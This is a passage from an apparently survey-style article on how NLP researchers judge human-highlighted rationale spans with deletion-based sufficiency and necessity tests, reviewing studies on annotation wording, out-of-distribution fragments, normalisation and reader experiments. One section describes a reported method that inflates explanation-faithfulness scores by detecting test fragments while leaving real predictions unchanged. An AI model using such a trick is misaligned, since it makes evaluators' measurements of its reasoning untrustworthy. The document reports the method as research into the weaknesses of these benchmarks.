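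Later results make the effect of wording look less dependable. Jakobsen and colleagues used the removal instruction for 500 CoS-E questions, and their annotators marked 33.0% of the words on average, well above Chiang and Lee's 20% and within the range that the vague instructions produced. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the annotators were different people who chose their own answers, and Jakobsen and colleagues did not try a second wording on the same questions.

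*Explaining Why* (Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, 2022) compared the instruction wordings of Zaidan and colleagues and Sen and colleagues. All 332 participants labelled the same ten film reviews. One group marked the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, or not to, and another marked all the words and phrases that suggest the label. Four other groups had different instructions, including one to mark between 10% and 20% of the words. The typical participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, depending on the group, and the differences between the six groups were not statistically significant.

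This is the best evidence against the view that annotators mark different spans when the wording is "most important" rather than "all". It is not conclusive, because Sullivan and colleagues analysed only 18 people per group and individuals varied widely. Among those given the Zaidan wording, a quarter marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%. The experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points. It also did not include the removal instruction.

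The interface had a much larger effect. When participants could drag the cursor over several words, the typical share was 14.2%. It fell to 5.7% when they had to click each word separately, and to 4.5% when the instructions also asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases". People who could drag tended to mark "worst movie I have seen", while those who had to click tended to mark "worst movie". Some of the extra words may have little to do with the annotator's reasons. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), a study of entailment, annotators' written explanations of their labels mentioned on average only 57% of the words they had highlighted.

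Sullivan and colleagues also asked some participants to mark the words that pointed to the label they had rejected. The typical participant marked 3.5% to 4.8% of the words, compared with 10.3% to 12.9% for the chosen label. Annotators given ordinary instructions leave this opposing evidence unmarked, but that should raise both sufficiency and necessity scores, so it is unlikely to explain low ones. In a mostly negative review with some praise, the highlighted span contains only criticism, so the model should be at least as confident in "negative" when it sees only the span. Deleting the span leaves the praise, which should push the prediction towards "positive".

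### Human spans as the standard for models

If the annotators were answering a different question, their spans are a poor standard for what a model should rely on. Researchers still use them as that standard. Jakobsen and colleagues describe comparing models with human spans as a way to find out whether the models are "right for the right reasons", and note that others train models on the spans to teach them which features to use. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) evaluates a model's explanations against the words that at least half of the annotators marked.

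The account of Pruthi and colleagues supports a narrower use of highlights. If a system is supposed to show people evidence they can check, passages that people marked for that purpose are a reasonable target. But suppose a review contains five criticisms and the annotator marked two of them as convincing support. The benchmark gives a model that relies on the other three, which are also good evidence, the same score as a model that relies on the word "horror", because neither overlaps with the marked passages.

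The wording of the instructions can determine which explanation method looks best. Chiang and Lee used Cohen's kappa to measure how well five methods agreed with their human spans for the film reviews. When the spans marked words that "support" the sentiment, the Gradient method scored 0.42 and the related Integrated Gradient method scored 0.39. When they marked words whose removal would lower confidence, Gradient still scored 0.42, but Integrated Gradient rose to 0.47, the highest of the five.

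## The view that the deletion test misleads

The explanations so far assume that a model's response to a text with parts deleted shows how it uses the full text. If the deletion test doesn't show this, we may learn little from a low score about either the annotator or the model, and better instructions for annotators would not help much.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

RoBERTa was trained on complete sentence pairs from E-SNLI. In the sufficiency test it receives about five words, usually without the grammar that connected them, so the input is out-of-distribution. Its prediction may change because the missing words were evidence, or only because the remaining words no longer form normal text.

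Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be for an image classifier. When they replaced a random 90% of each photo's pixels with a uniform value, the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photos damaged in the same way averaged 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the first classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

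In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think this argument needs strengthening. They point out that when a single trained model's confidence falls after someone replaces some words, the replacement is undoubtedly the cause. Training on fragments might change how a model responds, but it would also produce a different model.

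Their own objection is that the response depends on things nobody meant to measure. Suppose a model learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and a researcher tests it by replacing a word with a blank placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in the sentiment data, so the prediction for it depends largely on the model's design and its random starting values. Every score for this model includes that arbitrary prediction, so the score partly reflects chance, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data.

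### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed deleting the supposedly important parts from every training and test example, then training a new model on what is left. If the new model does much worse, the deleted parts probably mattered. They checked this on artificial data in which only four of 16 features carried information about the label. They deleted the useless features first, and accuracy fell quickly without retraining but held with retraining until all twelve were gone.

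Retraining after deletion takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified image datasets and trained five models on each. Retraining also tests a different model from the one under study, as they acknowledge, and the new model may use evidence that the original ignored. Suppose a classifier recognises an abusive comment by one of its two insults. If a researcher deletes that insult throughout the data and retrains, the new classifier can learn to use the other one. Accuracy then stays the same, and the deleted insult looks unimportant, although the original classifier relied on it.

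Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add that retraining leaks the correct label. Human-highlighted spans would have this problem too. WikiAttack annotators mark nothing in most harmless comments, so a retrained model could learn that any comment with a gap contained an attack.

Deletion tests that retrain the model can also give better scores to explanations that are no more informative about it. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, took maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier and blurred them, which cannot add any information about the classifier. One kind of blurring improved the maps' scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another in 74. The researchers attribute this to the shape of the deleted area. In a test on bird photos that chose pixels without using the model, accuracy after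 retraining was 71% when a random half of the pixels was deleted and 28% when a single rectangle covering half the photo was deleted.

People often highlight continuous phrases. If text behaves like images, deleting any phrase will disrupt the model's prediction more than deleting the same number of scattered words. The fair comparison for a highlighted phrase would then be a random phrase of the same length.

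### Training on damaged texts

Another remedy is to train the model on fragments before the test. For each training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. The resulting models were up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate on damaged texts than ordinary models. On intact texts, their accuracy was an average of 0.7 points lower across six datasets.

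Madsen and colleagues left half of the texts in each training batch intact and masked a random share of the words in the others, anywhere from none to all. RoBERTa trained this way lost no accuracy on intact texts across 16 datasets, though it needed up to about twice as many passes through the data. They also tested statistically whether the network's internal activity on masked texts looked unusual. Only the models trained on masked texts passed consistently, although they still failed on a few datasets when every word was masked. Passing means that the test found no sign that the inputs were out-of-distribution, which doesn't prove that they were in-distribution.

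Both methods avoid retraining for every set of spans, and researchers can deploy the same model they test. But the methods can't show how an existing, ordinarily trained model uses a span. Masked training also suits models that learned to fill in blanks during pretraining. Madsen and colleagues leave models that predict the next word, such as chatbots, to future work. They suggest that it may be enough to tell an instruction-following model that parts of the text are redacted.

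### Removing words or masking them

The result of a deletion test can depend on how the words are removed. Hase and colleagues compared five methods: deleting the words, replacing them with a placeholder, setting their internal representations to zero, blocking the model's attention to them, and averaging the predictions over plausible substitutes. They applied each method to the same randomly chosen words in film-review snippets and SNLI pairs. Ordinary models performed best with placeholders and blocked attention. Averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

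Carton and colleagues removed words, which Hase and colleagues found to be up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa on the film-review snippets. Carton and colleagues' sufficiency scores may therefore be somewhat too low, but this probably doesn't overturn their findings. Kamp and colleagues compared removal with masking on 14 versions of their tasks, and the average score had the same sign under both methods in 13 versions for BERT and 12 for Pythia, which had not learned a placeholder in pretraining.

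Researchers have also tried perturbing the internal representations of words instead of deleting them, to keep the input more natural. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* mentions such tests, but still treats deletion scores as specific diagnostic tests that should be read alongside other evidence.

### What a model predicts from nothing

Even a model that handled fragments perfectly would have a default prediction, and this alone can produce a high sufficiency score. The empty highlight for the friendly Wikipedia comment "makes sense . have a good one ." scored 0.971 for sufficiency because the model of Carton and colleagues also predicts "no attack" for an empty input, with a probability only 0.029 lower than for the full comment. The same highlight has a necessity of 0 because removing it leaves the comment unchanged.

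Normalising reduces the sufficiency to 0 as well. Across WikiAttack, it greatly lowered the sufficiency of highlights in harmless comments, which had scored better than highlights of actual attacks.

Normalising closed FEVER's gap in necessity between supporting and refuting evidence. A model's default prediction could have created that gap. For example, a hypothetical model might give "supports" a probability of 0.80 on an empty input and give its chosen label 0.98 on full texts.

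| | Supported claim | Refuted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label on the full text | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Probability of the label on an empty input | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Most that any deletion is likely to take away | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Necessity, if deleting the span takes away half of that | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Normalised necessity | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The even scores on FEVER don't establish that both kinds of evidence matter equally. The deleted span includes the claim, so both labels could score close to 1 no matter how little the evidence contributed.

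Normalisation corrects for a model's default prediction on empty input, so that default can't explain the gaps between labels that remained on Movie and MultiRC. The gaps could still arise if a model favours one label when a text is damaged, because normalisation doesn't correct for that.

The empty input is also a poor reference point, because it is even further from the training data than a fragment is. Madsen and colleagues hid every word of their test texts and found that models trained in the usual way then did worse than a rule that always guesses the most common label. Researchers also represent "no text" in different ways. Chrysostomou and Aletras use a sequence of zeros instead of an empty input, so two teams could get different normalised scores from the same model and span.

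Normalising can even make a weak model look good. Logistic regression was rarely confident on SST, but its normalised sufficiency and necessity scores there were very high because its null differences were small.

*Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses a different correction, rescaling each score by the lowest and highest scores possible for that model and text. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average fall in probability as more words are deleted. On a set of short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be high for the first and low for the second. Rescaling changed the ranking of models but rarely the ranking of explanation methods within one model. By the same logic, comparing two sets of spans on one model is safer than comparing one set across two models.

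### Scores that move while accuracy stands still

The out-of-distribution argument can explain why RoBERTa's normalised scores kept changing after its accuracy had levelled off. Training only rewards correct labels on full texts, so successive versions of a model can label full texts the same way and still respond differently to fragments.

Carton and colleagues saw similar changes in the LSTM. Human-highlighted spans had low but positive scores even before RoBERTa had trained on the task. With logistic regression, they varied the setting that controls how closely the model fits its training data. Normalised scores generally rose with accuracy, but on MultiRC they rose even though accuracy never got above a trivial level, so a span's scores can improve even when the model cannot do the task.

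Averaging scores over several trained models reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the models share. Kamp and colleagues trained each model three times and Hase and colleagues ten times, whereas the main results of Carton and colleagues come from the version with the best validation accuracy.

### A score for the surrounding words

In the six datasets Kamp and colleagues used, highlights covered from about 1% of the text in a grammar task to 46% in the film-review snippets. If their scores measured how informative a span is, the same spans would have to be, on average, incomplete for BERT but better than the full text for ModernBERT.

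This is part of their case for reading the score as a measure of the context, which they call "contextual impact". The formula supports this reading, since a full text is the span plus its context. Suppose a model given only the phrase "a dull film" assigns "negative" a probability of 0.70. In one review, further complaints raise this to 0.98. In another, the remaining complaints and compliments balance out, so the full text also gives 0.70. The drop from the full text to the phrase alone is 0.28 in the first review and 0 in the second, although the phrase is equally informative in both.

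But the context both adds evidence and turns a fragment back into a normal text, and the score can't separate these two effects. BERT's lower probabilities with the span alone could mean that it uses more of the context as evidence, or that it handles broken sentences worse.

The same problem affects the comparison between generous spans, which include every word that any annotator marked, and strict spans, which include only the words they all marked. The generous spans score better, and Kamp and colleagues conclude that several people's views are better than those of one strict annotator. But the generous spans are also longer, so they look more like ordinary posts, and the strict span is empty when the annotators have no marked word in common. A fairer test would pad the strict spans with random words from the same post until they were as long as the generous ones.

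### Raising the scores without changing the answers

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a model's ordinary behaviour does little to constrain these scores. They trained a second model to detect whether an input was a full text, a machine-chosen highlight alone, or a text with its highlight deleted, and which label the highlight belonged to. They then put this detector in front of the original classifier.

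Full texts still go to the classifier, so its predictions and highlights stay the same. The system gives the label a probability of 1 when the detector recognises a highlight by itself, and 0 when it recognises a text without its highlight. On film reviews, necessity rose sharply for every method of choosing highlights.

| How the highlights were chosen | Original necessity | Necessity with the detector |
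|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Even random highlights scored higher with the detector than any real method had scored originally. Sufficiency rose by only 0.05 on average because it had less room to improve. The original classifier already gave its label an average probability of 0.858 from the highlight alone. The detector identified 85% to 94% of the film-review inputs correctly, which is evidence that fragments look very different from full reviews.

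Carton and colleagues scored human-highlighted spans with ordinary models, so the scores don't come from such a trick. Ordinary training does not reward a model for treating fragments strategically. The experiment shows only that two systems can give the same answer to nearly every real review and still have necessity scores of 0.18 and 0.89. Someone who cares only about real reviews has no reason to prefer one score to the other.

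Hsia and colleagues also doubt that making fragments familiar solves the problem. They tested EVAL-X, a method that trains a separate model on randomly masked texts and uses it to predict the correct label from the highlight alone. For each film review, they took the original classifier's prediction and highlighted the ten words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. They chose these words without considering how the classifier had reached its prediction, but EVAL-X still predicted the correct label 83.7% of the time. With 100 words it reached 92.4%, compared with 92.5% for the original classifier on full reviews.

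This matters for human-highlighted spans because annotators tend to mark words, such as "horrendous", that are typical of a label. Those words can look sufficient even if the classifier relied on something else in the review, and training on masked texts doesn't remove that possibility.

### Differences between datasets

The main reply is that the scores still follow a sensible pattern. Normalising made it clearer that spans are generally less necessary in the single-text tasks than in the document-and-question tasks, as expected, since reviews are repetitive. If the scores were mostly noise from broken text, they would be unlikely to follow the structure of the tasks.

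Results from Hase and colleagues allow a partial check, although the study used machine-chosen words instead of human-highlighted spans. For each text, the researchers tried up to about 1,000 random sets of words and kept the one with the best score. The table compares ordinary models with models trained on masked texts. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Evidence Inference contains questions about clinical trials.

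| Dataset | Necessity, ordinary | Necessity, masked training | Drop with span alone, ordinary | Drop with span alone, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.87 | 0.85 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| BoolQ | 0.56 | 0.32 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.43 | 0.26 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| MultiRC | 0.35 | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| FEVER | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

Masked training lowered necessity on all five datasets, on BoolQ by almost half, but did not change the datasets' ranking by necessity. It did change their ranking by sufficiency. SNLI was close to FEVER and BoolQ with ordinary models, but was clearly the worst once the models had learned to handle masked text. Differences in necessity therefore seem less affected by this correction than differences in sufficiency. Part of SNLI's lead in necessity comes from the set-up, because the question or claim always stayed in the input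 on the other four datasets.

Hase and colleagues attribute the generally worse scores after masked training to how ordinary models behave on unfamiliar inputs, where it is easier to find a set of words that pushes their confidence to one extreme or the other. The direction of the error for human-highlighted spans also depends on how models respond to such inputs. If damaging a text generally makes a model less sure of its original prediction, it lowers sufficiency and raises necessity. Damage could then explain why human-highlighted spans have low sufficiency, but not why they have low necessity. The exception is when a text's label is also the model's default, because damage may then leave the prediction unchanged.

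Hsia and colleagues found that deleting a random tenth of the words in a film review lowered the probability BERT gave its predicted label by only 0.01 on average. Human-highlighted spans in the same kind of reviews cover about 11% of the words, and deleting them lowered RoBERTa's probability by at least 0.3. The comparison is rough because the models differed and the randomly deleted words were scattered instead of forming phrases. Even so, gaps in the text are unlikely to explain most of a difference that large, and the annotators had probably marked words that mattered to the model.

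Sufficiency looks much less meaningful on long reviews by the same comparison. When BERT saw only a random tenth of a film review, its probability fell by just 0.06, a sufficiency of about 0.94. In the same test on MultiRC, the probability fell by 0.39. A human-highlighted span could therefore score 0.90 on a film review and be no better than random words, while the same score on MultiRC would be well above the score for random words.

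## Whether the spans are sufficient and necessary for other people

If an annotator has marked good evidence, another person should be able to work out the label from the span alone. Researchers can test this by showing people only the span. They can also train a model on the spans, so that it learns to handle fragments. The four explanations predict different results for these tests.

| Explanation of the low scores | Other people, given only the span | A model trained on the spans |
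|---|---|---|
| Annotators misreport | often miss the label, unless the marked words are a convincing substitute for the real reason | gains little, with the same exception |
| Models decide on different grounds | reach the label | improves, because it has only the marked evidence to learn from |
| Annotators answered a different question | reach the label if the instructions asked for convincing evidence | varies with the instructions |
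| The deletion test misleads | reach the label | improves, because fragments are now familiar |

Neither test can distinguish the second explanation from the fourth, because both predict success in both columns. Training also introduces errors. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) points out that a model trained only on full texts makes spans look less informative than they are, while a model trained on spans can make them look more informative by learning from label leakage. Human readers who get no feedback have little chance to learn which highlighting patterns go with which label.

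If a model can't predict the label from a span but readers can, the evidence is there, and the failure may be due to the model or the deletion test. If readers can't either, the annotator may have left out some of the evidence, or the instructions may not have required all of it. Sometimes the model succeeds and readers fail, as with many of the inputs that Feng and colleagues reduced to one word.

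In the necessity test, readers label the text with the span removed. If they and the model both still choose the original label, the remaining text probably repeats the span's evidence. If only the model does, it may be using something that people would not accept as evidence.

### Readers who see only the span

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) mainly wanted to evaluate their own method of choosing spans by machine, but they included human-highlighted spans for comparison. They randomly sampled 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC questions and showed each span to three crowdworkers, who chose a label and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They took the majority label as the readers' answer. The randomly selected spans were about as long as the average human span.

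| What readers saw | Film reviews: correct | Film reviews: confidence | MultiRC: correct | MultiRC: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-highlighted span | 99% | 3.44 | 87% | 3.50 |
| Continuous passage chosen by the new method | 92% | 3.31 | 69% | 2.78 |
| Random continuous passage | 84% | 3.18 | 65% | 2.85 |
| Random scattered words | 65% | 2.09 | 58% | 2.56 |

The 99% score on film reviews makes it very unlikely that annotators marked the wrong words. However, human spans covered 31% of the text in this version of the dataset, compared with 11.3% in the version that Carton and colleagues tested, probably because DeYoung and colleagues had people add missing evidence. Readers might do worse with the shorter spans. Film reviews are also an easy case, since a random third of a review was enough for a score of 84%.

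The MultiRC result is more informative, because readers scored 22 points higher with the human spans than with random passages. The errors in the other 13% of cases are harder to explain. Jain and colleagues did not test people on the full passages, so some of these questions may have been confusing or wrongly labelled. With only 100 questions, the margin of error is also about seven points either way. The readers still probably did better with about a fifth of the passage than a BERT-based model did with all of it, since the model's F1 score was only 0.68.

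The last two rows of the table show that people also have trouble with broken text. On film reviews, readers scored 19 points lower with scattered words than with a continuous passage of the same length. The human spans in this study were mostly phrases and sentences, so the good results may not carry over to E-SNLI, where a span is often a few separate words. Wiegreffe and colleagues accept the study as evidence that spans are sufficient for people when the text contains the answer. They object to highlights for reasoning tasks such as entailment, which this study did not test.

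An earlier experiment with photographs did include people who saw the photos in full. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, gave crowdworkers a blurred photo and a question about it, such as how many players are visible. The workers rubbed the photo with the mouse to sharpen the parts they needed for the answer. A second group then answered the questions from the partly sharpened photos.

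| What the first group had in front of them | Second group's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blurred photo and question | 75.2% |
| Blurred photo, question and correct answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred photo, question, correct answer and the original sharp photo | 71.2% |
| No first group: the second group saw the original photo | 80.0% |

At best, readers lost only 1.3 points by relying on regions that someone else had chosen. Workers who did not know the answer sometimes stopped too early, for example after finding two of three players. The workers who could see the original photo chose the least useful regions. Das and colleagues found that this version of the task was counterintuitive, because the workers had to imagine someone answering without the photo.

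Text annotators are usually in the same position, since they have read the whole text and often know the label. They may know exactly what decided the label and still misjudge what another reader needs. Their spans could then be insufficient even if they reported their reasons accurately.

The photo results probably overstate how sufficient the regions were. The rest of each photo stayed visible as a blur, and Das and colleagues give no score for people who saw only the blurred version, so some of the 78.7% may have come from the blur or from guessing.

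### Spans that people have checked

Researchers can also have people check the spans before a model sees them. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* for sentiment, question similarity and reading comprehension, in English and Chinese. Language students who knew the correct answer marked all the words that supported it and sorted them into sets, each meant to be enough by itself.

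Three experienced annotators then rated on a three-point scale whether each set could support the answer. A set needed an average of 3 to pass, so all three had to be sure. They also rated whether the students had marked all the evidence, and this rating had to average at least 2.6. Failed spans went back to the students, and Wang and colleagues discarded any that still failed after three rounds.

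*An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used nearly the same procedure for sentences with a missing word. Raters judged whether they could not, probably could or definitely could supply the word from the span alone. In both projects, people rated the spans instead of using them to label the text. This is a weaker test, because someone who already knows that a review is negative can easily see a doubtful phrase as support for that label.

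Human-marked spans can be poor if nobody checks them. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a review of 108 spans in which crowdworkers had marked errors in computer-generated text. The researchers judged only 45.3% of the spans correct, although the workers had passed a qualification test. Finding errors is a different task from highlighting reasons for a label, so the share of correct spans could be much higher in ordinary highlighting.

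Wang and colleagues also tested models that had been trained on ordinary full texts. These are the English results for RoBERTa-base.

| Task | Full text | Span alone | Text without the span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (% correct) | 93.8 | 92.4 | 70.6 |
| Question similarity (% correct) | 92.7 | 89.3 | 54.8 |
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 71.7 | 80.8 | not tested |

With spans that people had approved, the model lost only 1.4 points on sentiment and 3.4 on question similarity. Its better score on reading comprehension is less impressive than it looks, because the span contains the answer and omits about nine tenths of the passage, so few wrong answers remain.

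When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the spans, the probability of the correct sentiment label fell by 0.084 on average, a sufficiency of about 0.92. Carton and colleagues measured about 0.85 for RoBERTa with the program-generated spans of SST, the source of most of these English sentiment texts. Some of the difference comes from the formula, since Wang and colleagues let rises in probability offset falls. But the result suggests that ordinary models can handle fragments that contain the evidence. A direct test would run checked and unchecked spans for the same texts through the same model.

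The raters' checks did less to establish necessity. The raters had agreed that little or no evidence remained outside the spans, yet RoBERTa still labelled 70.6% of the sentiment texts correctly with the spans removed. Guessing would have given 50% if the two labels were about equally common. The model may have used shortcuts, or the raters may have missed faint clues. A person forced to choose between "positive" and "negative" might also do better than chance on the remaining text, but nobody in the study had to do this. Wang and colleagues themselves object that neither label is right for such a text, and that the model cannot output "neither".

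### Removing evidence from a fact-check

Fact-checking models often have a third option, "not enough information". Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) used it in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* to compare how people and models respond when part of the evidence is missing. Their datasets were FEVER, HoVer (whose claims require facts from several Wikipedia articles) and VitaminC (which pairs claims with slightly different versions of the same sentence).

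They removed either a whole sentence or a part that the sentence doesn't need to be grammatical, such as an adverb, a date or a subordinate clause. For example, without "in 1935", a sentence about the discovery of uranium-235 no longer refutes the claim that it was discovered in 2005. Because the remaining text reads normally, broken text is a less likely explanation for the models' responses.

Atanasova and colleagues started from claims that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT had all classified correctly with the full evidence. After the deletions, they collected 1,000 cases in which all three models treated the evidence as still sufficient, 1,000 in which all three treated it as insufficient, and 1,000 in which the models disagreed. Three crowdworkers, instructed not to use outside knowledge, judged each case and agreed closely.

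| Models' response | People: enough, the missing part was irrelevant | People: enough, the rest repeats it | People: not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three: enough | 524 | 46 | 430 |
| The models disagree | 150 | 27 | 823 |
| All three: not enough | 18 | 10 | 972 |

In 430 of the 1,000 cases where all three models kept their original predictions, people said that necessary information was missing. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the models were relying on patterns in the claims or on facts from pretraining. Either would mean that the models made their decisions on different grounds from people.

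Repeated evidence explains only 46 of the cases in that row. The original documents could still contain more repetition, because the models saw only the evidence sentences that annotators had selected, not the rest of each Wikipedia page.

Deletions that leave normal sentences behind seem to cause few false alarms in the deletion test. If removing words had simply confused the models, they should often have asked for more evidence after losing an irrelevant phrase. In the bottom row, however, people judged the remaining evidence sufficient in only 28 of the 1,000 cases. This tells us little about deletions that leave five disconnected words.

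The models failed to detect missing sentences more often than missing phrases. Among the cases where all three models still gave a verdict, people found the evidence insufficient in 156 of 200 sentence deletions from HoVer and 119 of 200 from FEVER, but in only 49 to 55 of 200 phrase deletions from each dataset. One FEVER claim is that *The Endless River* is an album by a band formed in 1967. To check it, a reader needs both the sentence that names the band as Pink Floyd and the one that gives its founding year as 1965. Among the smaller deletions, the models detected missing dates most often, 63% of the time, and missing adverbs least often, 21%.

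Atanasova and colleagues chose the cases by how the models behaved, so the 43% is not the rate to expect from random deletions. The crowdworkers also had to say why a missing part was unnecessary, so they must have known what had been removed. Like the raters of Wang and colleagues, they judged whether the evidence was enough but did not have to reach the verdict from it themselves.

Training on examples with missing evidence improved the models' F1 scores on this test by up to 17.8 points, so their failure to detect missing evidence came at least partly from their earlier training. Newer systems still have trouble detecting it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) adds that what researchers can conclude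 from such a test depends on how they made the evidence insufficient. For example, a model that detects a missing date may not detect a missing qualification.

### Edits that change the label

Asking people to edit a text so that its label changes also shows what they treat as decisive. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowdworkers rewrite 2,500 film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to produce a coherent review and avoid unnecessary changes. Two workers edited each review, typically spending about five minutes on it.

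An editor has to deal with all the evidence that would preserve the old label, whereas an annotator can stop after marking one good reason. Minimal edits should therefore come closer to what the necessity test requires. But the two editors of a review often changed different words. On average, both had changed 25.5% of the positions that either had changed. This overlap fell from 41.6% in reviews of up to 50 words to 16.2% in the longest ones. There seems to be no single set of words that people must change in a long review.

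Some edits also leave the apparent evidence untouched. One worker turned a positive sentence about the world of Atlantis into a negative one by changing "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Another put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and asked who the film-makers were kidding. An annotator highlighting the original would probably mark "fantastic" or "realistic", and those words remain after the edit. The edit changes how the reviewer uses them, and no particular word in the original marks the praise as sincere.

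Kaushik and colleagues also collected edits of SNLI pairs and had three other workers check each new label. People therefore agreed that the edits changed the answer, but models often got the new label wrong. BERT, trained on original pairs, lost more than 30 points of accuracy on pairs with a rewritten premise. On film reviews, an LSTM's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 55.7%, though BERT's fell less. The edited texts are complete and coherent, so missing words cannot explain these failures. The results support the view that these models decide on different grounds than people do. The RoBERTa model that Srikanth and Rudinger tested on rewritten premises did considerably better.

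Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, compared edited words with highlighted ones by replacing each kind with random words in the training reviews. They then tested a simple classifier on Yelp reviews, where patterns specific to film reviews are less useful. Replacing the edited words lowered its accuracy by 28.7 points, while replacing all the other words raised it by 1.5. With the highlighted reviews of Zaidan and colleagues, replacing the highlighted words lowered accuracy by 16.9 points, and replacing the rest lowered it by 14.6.

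The edits seem to separate decisive words from the rest more cleanly than the highlights do. However, the two experiments used different reviews, and the highlighted reviews were much longer, so scrambling their unmarked text destroyed far more text. SNLI would allow a fairer comparison because it has both edits and the E-SNLI highlights.

### The missing experiment

If readers can reach the correct label from a span alone, the span contains enough information. But neither their success nor a model's high score shows that the span influenced the original annotator, who may have decided on other grounds.

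To find out what a span contributes to people's decisions, researchers would have to remove it before people make up their minds. They would recruit new annotators from the same kind of population as the original ones, give them the same labelling instructions, and assign them at random to one of these conditions:

- the full text
- the span alone
- the text without the span
- a random passage as long as the span
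- the text without such a random passage
- no text, only the question or claim if there is one

None of the reader studies above included all of these conditions. Jain and colleagues used the span and the random passage, and Das and colleagues used the full photo and the chosen regions. In the fact-checking study, people judged what was missing instead of labelling the text without it.

Earlier studies have used parts of this procedure. In *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (2022), each rater checked answers either only with or only without machine-made highlights in the passage, so that experience with one version could not affect the other. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022), people labelled film reviews from machine-chosen spans covering 10% to 50% of the text, and each person saw a review only once. Strings of dots of random length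 replaced the hidden words so that participants could not work out the review's length.

Researchers could score readers with the same formulas as the model, replacing the model's probability with the share of readers who choose a label. Suppose 95% of readers label a set of reviews correctly from the full text, 90% from the spans, 85% from the rest and 50% with no text. Normalised sufficiency for people is then (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or 0.89, and normalised necessity is (0.95 − 0.85) / (0.95 − 0.50), or 0.22. If a model scored 0.22 for sufficiency on the same spans, the spans would not explain the low score, because they are sufficient for most readers. If it scored 0.22 for necessity, it would match the readers, and the low score would reflect similar evidence elsewhere in the reviews.

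Readers should also be able to answer "cannot tell", since a forced choice would not distinguish weak evidence from none. To find out whether problems with the spans come from careless or mistaken annotators or from unsuitable instructions, researchers could collect two sets of spans for each text, one under the usual wording and one under an instruction based on removal. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% would take roughly 430 independent judgements per condition, somewhat more than the 300 that Jain and colleagues collected per condition for each dataset. It would take more if several readers label the same text.

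## Whether training a model on the spans closes the gap

If a model trained on spans can label new spans correctly, the spans must contain something that predicts the label. If a model trained on full texts fails on those spans, it does so because the input is unfamiliar or because it learned to rely on other features. If the span-trained model fails too, either the spans lack the information needed to predict the label or the task is too hard for that model.

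### Three ways to train and test

Carton and colleagues compared three versions of RoBERTa: one trained and tested on full texts, one trained on full texts but tested on spans, and one trained and tested on spans. They expected the first to be the most accurate, because it has all the evidence and is tested on the same kind of input it was trained on.

At least one of the other versions beat it on every dataset except SST and WikiAttack. Training on spans also raised span-only accuracy on four of the six datasets, most notably on E-SNLI. Carton and colleagues judge the spans strong on FEVER, MultiRC and Movie, mixed on E-SNLI, and poor on SST and WikiAttack.

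Sufficiency would not have predicted how the ordinary model's accuracy changed when it received spans instead of full texts. Sufficiency was about 0.85 on both MultiRC and SST, but accuracy rose on MultiRC and fell on SST. On E-SNLI, where sufficiency was 0.77, accuracy fell by a large amount.

The SST result suggests that unfamiliar input isn't the only cause of the gap, because even a model trained on fragments did no better with the spans than with full texts. The program that marked the spans probably missed some useful evidence in the other two thirds of each snippet. The WikiAttack result is less informative, because only 1,049 of its comments have spans, which is very little training data.

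### How accuracy can rise when sufficiency is imperfect

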